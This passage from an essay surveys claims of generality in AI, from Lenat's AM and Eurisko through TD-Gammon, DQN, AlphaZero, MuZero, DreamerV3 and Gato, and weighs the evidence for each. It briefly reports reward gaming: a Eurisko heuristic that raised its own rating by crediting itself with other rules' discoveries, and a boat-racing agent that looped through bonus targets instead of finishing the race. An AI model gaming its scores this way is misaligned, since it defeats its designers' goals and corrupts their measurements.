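Dietterich complained mainly that nobody had run the experiments that could decide between these accounts. By 1987 Lenat had published a third explanation with Feigenbaum, that AM and Eurisko had lacked a massive stock of everyday knowledge, which his next project, Cyc, was meant to supply. The three explanations have different implications for other domains. If the heuristics explain AM's success, its method should carry over to any field with good heuristics, but if Lisp explains it, someone first has to find a language that fits the new field as well as Lisp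 fits mathematics.

### Eurisko's eight domains

Eurisko began as an attempt to have heuristics improve other heuristics. Lenat assumed that AM's methods would work on heuristics as they had on mathematical concepts, but the results were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic was mainly an IF part and a THEN part, which could be more than a page of Lisp, and small changes to that much code mostly produced nonsense.

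Lenat solved this by dividing the code among many small slots. Many rules, for example, printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for final printing and moved that code there. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old methods for combining and altering concepts began to work again. Those methods were nearly independent of the domain, so people had to adapt the program to a new field almost entirely through the way they represented its concepts. Haase concluded that a discovery program can succeed in a domain only if the form of its representation is closely tied to the meaning, so that a small change in form makes a small and sensible change in meaning.

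In chip design, for example, Eurisko first described a chip as regions of semiconductor with electric fields across them. It quickly reinvented well-known parts such as the MOSFET transistor, because they were short to describe in those terms. James Gibbons, the team's expert at Stanford, decided that this level of description was too low, and the team switched to describing paths of conduction. Eurisko could make some adjustments itself. When its lists of a device's parts became too long, it divided them into gates, doped regions and other types.

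| Domain | What came of it |
| --- | --- |
| Fleet design for a war game | Won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982 |
| Set theory and number theory | Rediscovered many of AM's results, but found no powerful new heuristics specific to either field |
| Lisp programming | Exposed a small bug in a version of Lisp; most changes to its own code were useless or harmful |
| Biological evolution | Simulated animals improved quickly when heuristics linked related mutations, and hardly at all with random ones |
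| Games in general | Applied general strategies to Go, at a low level of play |
| Three-dimensional microchips | Found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once |
| Heuristics | Learned, among other things, not to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions |
| Representation | Proposed new slots for describing concepts |

Eurisko's use in eight domains is weaker evidence of generality than it sounds. Lenat said it had found valuable concepts together with useful new heuristics in two of them, the war game and chip design, which were also the domains that best met his criteria for a suitable field.

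The domains could also all be formalized or simulated inside a computer. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains that a program can run its own experiments only in such fields, and lists mathematics, games, programming and "precious few others". The program can discover only what the simulation contains, so one that experiments in a simulated world built on Newton's laws can rediscover those laws but will never find relativity.

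### The fleet that won twice

In the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a space fleet, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played it before the 1981 tournament. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, the type of fleet the game's designers had calculated was best. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armored.

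In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. A second exchange left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. Several opponents resigned early, two of them (including the other finalist) without firing a shot.

Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat said that little of this might apply to real naval design. He thought the program did well partly because it had no common sense, while human players copied strategies that work in real life.

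The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmored ships. This win is better evidence than the first, because many of the old designs were now illegal or useless. A general rule Eurisko had learned in 1981, to choose a value just short of the extreme, helped it find the new fleet. But the second contest was still a version of the same game, and the program was still working with Lenat.

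Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the winning fleet and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. He couldn't measure the split because there was no fleet designed by either one alone to compare with the winner.

Eurisko's own ratings could be misleading too. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum score of 999, and Lenat's team couldn't see what was good about it. Whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The team eventually had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

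### TD-Gammon's learning rule

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon, in which two players race their checkers around a board by rolling dice. His program, TD-Gammon, estimated how likely each side was to win from a position. To choose a move, it evaluated the positions it could reach with its roll and picked the one with the best estimate. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random weights.

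The difficulty is that a game lasts dozens of moves and the result comes only at the end. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton had set out in 1988, deals with this by using each new estimate to correct the earlier ones. Let Yₜ be the network's estimate at move t that White will win. After the next move, each weight w changes by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

where ∇Yₜ is the rate at which the estimate Yₜ changes as w increases, and α sets the size of the steps. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the correction affects earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

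Suppose White's estimated chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the previous estimate now looks too low. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7, and suppose that for one weight the most recent rate is 0.2 and the one before it is 0.4, with no earlier rates. The weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.0048, which slightly raises the network's estimates for both positions. The network adjusts all its weights this way after every move, and over hundreds of thousands of games, information about who won spreads back to its estimates for opening positions.

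In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that a version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the checkers became about as good as Neurogammon, his earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert moves and used features he had designed by hand. When he added those features to TD-Gammon, it played even better.

| Version | Training games | Result against leading human players |
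| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost 1 point over 40 games |

Forty games are too few to measure skill precisely in a game with dice, but the program clearly played at or near the level of the best humans. Experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its choices. The later versions also looked ahead to the opponent's reply, so the results in the table don't come from the learning rule alone. The version without hand-made features is the cleanest evidence for the rule, and it was much weaker.

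### Pollack and Blair's hill climber

AM never got a proper control experiment, but TD-Gammon did. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), asked how far a much cruder learning method could get in the same game. They used a network with about 4,000 weights, all starting at zero, and no temporal-difference learning:

1. Copy the current champion and add a little random noise to its weights.
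2. Have the copy play the champion in a short series of games, in pairs with the same dice and the sides swapped.
3. If the copy wins clearly, at first by taking three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's.
4. Repeat.

The champion moves only 5% toward a winning copy because luck decides so many games. If each game were a coin flip, a copy no better than the champion would still win at least three out of four about 31% of the time. Small steps limit the damage from lucky copies while letting real improvements add up.

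After 100,000 rounds the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program Tesauro had released. Pollack and Blair did not claim to have matched TD-Gammon, but they argued that if a method this simple could learn decent backgammon, much of TD-Gammon's success was due to self-play and to the game itself.

They pointed to the dice in particular. A program that plays itself at a game without chance can settle into a few familiar lines, in which both sides play badly and neither exploits the other's mistakes. Dice keep pushing the players into new positions. They also allow a player who is behind to recover until late in the game, so a slightly better player has many chances to show it. Tesauro had also noted that backgammon games end even if both sides move at random, and that the dice make the chance of winning change fairly smoothly between similar positions, which is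 easier for a network to learn.

In 1998 Tesauro tested his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval and replied that the hill climber was substantially worse. He suggested that hill climbing had learned only a linear evaluation, which adds up a fixed value for each feature. Such an evaluation can't treat a checker as valuable in one formation and a liability in another. Pubeval was itself linear, so a linear player could do respectably against it. Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, and the results supported his suggestion.

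I think both sides were right about different parts of TD-Gammon's performance. Backgammon is easy enough for a program to learn that even random changes lead to passable play, so reaching that level through self-play is weak evidence for temporal-difference learning. TD-Gammon's progress from passable to expert play is much better evidence for Tesauro's method, because the hill climber did not reach expert level.

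### Chess, Go and the missing dice

If the dice mattered as much as Pollack and Blair thought, the method should have had more trouble in chess and Go, and at first it did. In 1994, Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski applied temporal-difference learning to Go on a small 9 × 9 board. Ordinary networks trained only by self-play did poorly. A network that had the board's layout built in and was exposed to competent play did much better, and beat a commercial program set to a low level.

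Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess (1995) used a database of expert games as well as temporal-difference learning, and won only about 13% of its games against the ordinary program GNU Chess. KnightCap, by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, did better a few years later. It combined temporal-difference learning with a deep search and began with sensible values for the pieces. In three days and 308 games on an internet chess server, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150. It learned much less well from playing itself. Human opponents took it into positions it would not have chosen, much as dice do in backgammon.

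These results fit Pollack and Blair's argument but don't prove it, because chess and Go differ from backgammon in many ways besides the dice. For example, a single capture can turn a winning position into a losing one, so evaluations of chess and Go positions are less smooth. A more direct test would change only the dice, perhaps by training the same network on backgammon with a fixed sequence of rolls.

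A method can still work in a domain that seems to lack a feature that helped it elsewhere. The domain may have the feature in a form that nobody has noticed, or people may find a substitute, as KnightCap's developers did. Eurisko produced useful chip designs once people had found a good way to describe chips, although Lenat's explanation of AM might have suggested that automated discovery would work only in mathematics. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in Go and chess through self-play without dice, using search to improve its moves during training and added randomness to vary its games.

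## One learning algorithm on many games and control tasks

TD-Gammon learned a single game, but in the 2010s researchers began running one learning algorithm on dozens of games, and later on robots and simulated worlds. This is generality in the "same algorithm, retrained" sense, so success depends much less on human help in each domain than it did with the General Problem Solver or expert systems.

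### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program was a deep Q-network, or DQN. It estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. If the estimates are good, the program can choose the action with the highest estimate. The network takes in four recent screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and outputs an estimate for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows.

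As in TD-Gammon, training uses each new estimate to correct the one before it. If action a earns reward r and leads to situation s′, then Q(s, a) should equal r plus γ times the value of the best action in s′. Training reduces the average squared gap between the two:

L(θ) = average of [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ is the network's weights and θ⁻ is an older copy of them. Suppose DQN's estimate for an action is 5.0, the action scores 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next action is also 5.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, so training raises the first estimate toward 5.95.

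Neural networks often became unstable when researchers trained them this way. Mnih and colleagues used two remedies. Successive screens look almost the same, so DQN stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them, a method called experience replay. It also computed its targets with the older weights θ⁻, which it updated only occasionally, because raising an estimate would otherwise often raise its own target as well. The team ran ablations on both remedies, and Kumaran and Hassabis wrote that switching off experience replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance".

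### Forty-nine games, five of them for tuning

Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. They then froze the settings and trained a new network on each of 49 games, chosen because results for earlier methods were available on all of them. The games' makers had designed them to entertain people, long before DQN existed. The team published every score, so readers know how many domains it tried, how DQN compared with earlier methods and where DQN failed.

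On the scoring scale, random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and scored more than 75% of the human level on 29. Those 29 include four of the five tuning games, all but Seaquest. Among the other 44 games, DQN passed the 75% mark on 25, or 57%, which is a better guide to how it would have done on another Atari game.

DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first reward. A program that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from until it earns one by chance. DQN did much better at Breakout, where it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it.

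The human comparison favors DQN in one way, because the tester practiced each game for about two hours, while DQN played each for about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long.

Scores differ enormously between games, so during training the team counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but it also meant that a 10-point reward and a 1,000-point reward counted equally in DQN's training.

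### Agent57 and the hardest Atari games

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. It built on an earlier agent called Never Give Up (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, *Agent57*, 2020). Never Give Up's total reward is the game's reward plus β times a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus gives the agent something to pursue in games like Montezuma's Revenge before it scores any points.

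Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and discount factor γ, and a controller picks whichever is earning the most points in the current game. The choice of γ matters in Skiing, where a player who misses a gate gets a five-second penalty but finds out only at the end of the run. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its value, so the program practically ignores it. If γ is 0.9999, the reward counts for 0.90 of its value. An earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human benchmark on Skiing with the higher γ but became very unstable when the researchers used it on every game. Agent57 can choose a γ for each game without human help.

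| Agent | Mean score (human = 100%) | Mean, counting no game above 100% | Games above the human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 |
| Never Give Up | 3,422% | 95.1% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 100% | 57 |

The ordinary mean score is a poor measure of generality because very high scores on some games can offset failures on others. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead, had the highest mean partly because it scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, but it did no better than random play on Venture.

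Researchers had been working on these games for years by 2020, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed their changes to fix known failures, so Agent57's 57 out of 57 probably overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar game. DQN's 25 out of 44 is less impressive but a better guide to performance on other games.

### AlphaZero: search and self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it trains:

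1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result.
2. AlphaZero explores 800 continuations. It favors moves that have a high probability, lead to good positions and have had few visits so far.
3. It chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with result z.
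4. Training moves v closer to z, and moves p closer to the search's visit proportions π.

The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then pushes the 10% toward 60%. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network learns by imitating the search, and a better network makes the next search better.

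AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go. It used the fact that a Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, which isn't true in chess, where pawns move only forward. It also assumed that every game has a winner. Silver and colleagues removed the first feature and allowed for draws. They kept the same network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, with these differences:

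| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grids describing a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training |
| Wins, draws, losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The researchers set the noise by a formula based on the typical number of legal moves. How moves were encoded seems to have mattered little. A simpler encoding in chess and shogi slowed training slightly but gave an almost identical final result.

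Chess and shogi were a real test of AlphaZero's algorithm because they suit convolutional networks less well than Go does. Go's rules depend on neighboring points and are the same all over the board. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on where it stands. AlphaZero still beat the chess program Stockfish, while examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

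### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of the game to work out what each move would lead to, while MuZero learns to predict this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with three parts. One turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how an action would change that list and what reward would follow, and the third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The list only has to help the program choose well, so it doesn't need to describe the board in full.

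MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for the average score on 57 Atari games, which AlphaZero could not play because it was built for two-player games with a single result at the end. The algorithm needed a few adjustments for Atari. It ran 50 simulations per search instead of the 800 used in board games, and it used different error measures for rewards and values.

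Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would open the way to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. MuZero could plan without a simulator, but it still learned by playing in a working copy of each game, which enforced the rules and reported the score. An engineer with no simulator of a factory would have to let a program like MuZero practice in the factory itself.

### One method for Dota 2 and a robot hand

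OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train OpenAI Five, a team of five programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It used the same algorithm to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the program's behavior.

The hand learned in simulation, where OpenAI kept varying physical properties such as friction and the cube's size so that the real world would be like one more variation. This is good evidence that one algorithm can learn both team strategy and finger control, but the engineers designed the inputs and rewards separately for each task. The algorithm also learned only how to handle the cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

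### DreamerV3: one configuration for 150 tasks

Learning algorithms normally have to be retuned for new kinds of tasks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) states that moving an algorithm from video games to robotics takes substantial expertise and experimentation. The paper's algorithm, DreamerV3, uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and the building game Minecraft. The paper reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialized algorithms.

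DreamerV3 learns a "world model" that predicts the results of an action. It then trains mostly on simulated futures of up to 16 steps that this model generates. One network picks actions and another estimates how good the outcomes are.

Much of the work went into making fixed settings cope with signals of different sizes. One tool is the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. DreamerV3 applies it to numerical inputs and uses its inverse to space out the possible values when predicting rewards. Large rewards no longer swamp small ones, but the program can still tell them apart, which DQN could not.

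DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned series of lessons. Minecraft is a harder test of exploration than most Atari games because rewards are rare and each world has a different landscape. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes that DreamerV3 finds a diamond only occasionally.

DreamerV3 used one fixed configuration for all 150 tasks, which is stronger evidence than 150 separately tuned wins. But Hafner and colleagues report that they rejected other ways of scaling rewards because they found no settings that were stable across domains. So results in at least some of the domains seem to have influenced the algorithm's design, and we can't treat all 150 tasks as held out. DreamerV3 also trains a separate agent for each task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 preprint,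 left a single world model for many domains to future research.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) drew a much larger conclusion from results like these. They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They argued that almost any goal requires many abilities in a rich enough world. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location.

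"Reward Is Enough" (2021) suggested that the choice of reward might hardly matter. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects could do better by understanding tides, persuading people to help or founding a pebble-collecting company. Researchers would then not need separate goals for vision, language and social skills. The paper's evidence includes AlphaZero, which learned about openings, king safety and the mobility of pieces although it was rewarded only for the result of each game.

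The paper makes two claims. The first, that a good reward-maximizing agent would have these abilities, is hard to refute because the paper defines a good agent as one that succeeds at maximizing reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The second is a conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would develop general intelligence in practice. This could turn out to be false, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need. AlphaZero's success is some evidence for the conjecture, but the paper acknowledges that its examples are far narrower than the natural world.

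Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the first claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objected that its proponents keep showing that observed behavior is consistent with reward maximization instead of offering specific evidence for it. Glukhov, in *Reward is not enough* (2022), argued that maximizing reward can't explain knowledge, language, perception or social intelligence.

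Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, questioned the use of a single number as the reward. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward is its cleanliness score plus ten times its safety score. A big enough gain in cleanliness can then make up for any loss of safety, which the robot's owner may not want whatever the weights. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. It can, but someone still has to find the right weights, and a fixed limit on danger can't be expressed as a weight. This objection matters more for whether people would want such an agent than for whether it would be intelligent.

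### Cost, instability and badly designed rewards

Two critiques from 2018 described practical problems with deep reinforcement learning. Peter Henderson and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that the same algorithm with the same settings could produce very different results depending only on its random starting conditions. Alex Irpan, a researcher at Google, argued in a widely read blog post that deep reinforcement learning needed far too much experience, often failed for no clear reason and depended on rewards that were hard to design.

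Researchers have made the most progress on cost. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that learns much sooner. On the game Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 2,800 after a billion. (Agent57 still did better on some games in the end. It reached about 253,000 on Alien after 90 billion frames, compared with 84,000 for MEME after a billion.)

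After 200 million frames (about 38 days of play, the same amount that DQN had), a version of MuZero that reuses old games reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 231% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, beat the human score on the median game in a set of 26 after about two hours of play per game. So the approach doesn't inherently need the amount of experience that Irpan complained about, at least in Atari.

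Training is still unstable. After a billion frames, MEME's average score across runs was about 88,000 on Bank Heist, with a spread of 105,000, and 238,000 on Q*bert, with a spread of 272,000. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs of Agent57 per game, but used the highest average reached during training as the final score, so a later collapse in performance would not lower it. DreamerV3 uses fixed settings to avoid retuning for each domain, but a single configuration can still give different results from run to run.

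None of the game results resolves the objection about reward design, because a game comes with a score. Even a game's score may not reward the behavior people want. For example, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle through bonus targets forever instead of finishing the race.

### Plentiful trials and a clear score

Silver and Sutton, who had co-written "Reward is enough", described the limits of these successes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. They contrasted closed problems, which have one precisely defined reward, with open-ended problems, which have many rewards that seem ill-defined. They accepted that language models trained on human text had become far more general, but thought such models could not go beyond human knowledge without learning from experience.

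Silver and Sutton still believe reward can drive general intelligence, but they now give people a larger role in choosing it. They suggest a network that builds the reward from measurable signals according to what the user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later feedback would correct it. This is a sensible response to the difficulty of designing rewards, but they offer it as a sketch and report no experiment. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning without human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says the company will use no pretraining.

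In all the successful domains, the program could make almost unlimited attempts, and a computer could score each one. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training. At one trial a day, a program learning to schedule a hospital's operations would need about 120,000 years to complete as many trials. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh waiting times against deaths before a computer could score the trials. Because these two features contributed to all the successes, the successes are weaker evidence that the technique would work in other domains.

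Reinforcement learning has also worked on some real-world problems. Silver and Sutton list the cooling of data centers among its successes, where the energy bill provides a clear score. The robot hand worked outside its simulator because OpenAI could build a simulation that was close enough to reality. World models such as DreamerV3's may help algorithms learn more from a small amount of real experience. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical trials, such as testing a new drug, take time however good the algorithm is.

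Mathematics written in a formal language has both features. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks every step. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics has little in common with Atari games except that a computer can score the results.

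## Trained agents tested on changed or additional tasks

DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3 are evidence that one algorithm can learn many tasks, but each training run produced an agent for a single task. An agent with a high score may have learned to steer a ball, or it may have memorized which buttons to press at each point in one game. To find out which, researchers have to change the task after training. They then test the agent either with no practice on the new task (zero-shot) or after training it on a small amount of data from that task (fine-tuning).

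### Altered versions of Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the ordinary game with A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and then made small changes to the game. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network. It learns short cause-and-effect rules, such as that a ball hitting a brick earns a point, and then plans backward from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

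| Version of Breakout | A3C, screen only | A3C, with data on objects | Schema Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C had trained on only one layout, so all four changes were outside the range of its training. The low scores suggest that it hadn't learned how the paddle, ball and bricks affect one another. But without its score on ordinary Breakout, nobody can calculate how much the changes lowered its score. It had trained for only 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DQN had, so it may never have been good at the game.

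Another of their tests largely avoids this problem. Kansky and colleagues trained both systems until they stopped improving on a version in which bricks of certain colors cost a point. These bricks appeared in random places during training, but in the test they filled one half of the wall. A player who knows what the colors mean should aim at the other half. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, while A3C averaged 1.6 with data on objects and −3.8 without. (The scores varied a lot, with spreads of four to eight points.)

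The Schema Network transferred better partly because people had built more structure into it. It needed a separate vision system to identify the ball, paddle and bricks, and it worked only in games without randomness.

### New levels of the same game

An agent trained on Breakout sees only one layout, so any change to it is unfamiliar. A fairer test is to train an agent on many levels of a game and test it on new levels of the same kind. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a simple game they designed at OpenAI. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, and a computer can generate billions of different levels. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested each agent on levels it had never seen, using both DQN's small network design and a deeper one.

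| Training levels | DQN's design: solved in training | DQN's design: solved in the test | Deeper network: solved in training | Deeper network: solved in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

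An agent trained on 100 levels could solve nearly all of them and still fail on a third of new levels. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between performance on practiced and new levels nearly closed. In a maze game that looks much simpler, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and they needed more than 64,000 to close the gap completely. The number of training levels needed therefore depends on the game.

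Standard techniques against memorization, such as penalizing large weights, helped somewhat, but replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more. This fits the argument that dice helped TD-Gammon.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Agents memorized small training sets in almost every game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones.

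They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training scores gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers drew the levels at random instead, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. An Atari score is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can learn the game but weak evidence that the resulting agent could play a slightly different one.

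With more varied training data, the same learning algorithm could produce agents that generalize, as long as the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Even far stronger agents can fail in situations that their training rarely produced. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found unusual ways of playing Go that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman program, and a strong amateur learned to win with them.

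### Gato's single sequence

CoinRun agents handled many levels, but still only one game. DeepMind's Gato was an attempt at one network for hundreds of tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe how they turned everything into one sequence of numbers, called tokens, so that a transformer could process it like text:

- Text is split into common fragments, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
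- An image is cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into one item in the sequence.
- A button press is a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, is scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and rounded to one of 1,024 steps, which are numbered from 32,000. A force of zero becomes roughly 32,512.

Gato then learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. Training reduces

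L = −Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

where s_l is the token at position l, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns what to write or do next, but not what the next image will look like. To play a game, it predicts an action, the game carries it out, and the new screen joins the sequence. Many tasks look alike at the start, so the researchers usually began the sequence with part of a successful demonstration.

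DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, of which 596 were control tasks and eight were collections of text or captioned images. For the simulated control tasks, DeepMind trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning, then had Gato imitate their good runs. On a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist is 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three quarters.

Gato was trained on all of these tasks, so it had to retain many skills at once, which is difficult, but it didn't have to do anything new. Training on so many tasks also made it worse at Atari. It reached the average human score on 23 of 51 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better. They kept it small, at 1.2 billion weights, so that it could control a robot in real time.

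### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks that had been trained on only part of the data or not at all.

| Held-out task | Training on everything | Training on text and images only |
| --- | --- | --- |
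| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result, ahead of training on similar tasks only | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Worse than no training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than training on similar tasks only | Helped |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

Adding data from other domains helped on two of the four tasks. In Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than the others, even though Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues think this is because Boxing looks so different from the rest of the data. Text and images helped only in the 3D world, where the agent sees fairly natural-looking scenes. The pole and assembly tasks involve no images.

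All four tasks came from collections that included tasks Gato had trained on, so they tested it only slightly outside its training. Even so, Gato needed fine-tuning to perform them. In early trials without fine-tuning, showing it a demonstration of a new task made no significant difference to its performance, partly because only a few moments of a demonstration fit into its 1,024-token context window.

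Gato's most impressive result came from a real robot arm. In all of its training data on stacking, the robot put a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning that included 500 human demonstrations, Gato put a blue block on a green one 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. This is clearly positive transfer, but Gato had already trained on about 400,000 stacking episodes and the other network had trained on none of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hundreds of unrelated tasks in Gato's training helped.

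### XLand's generated games

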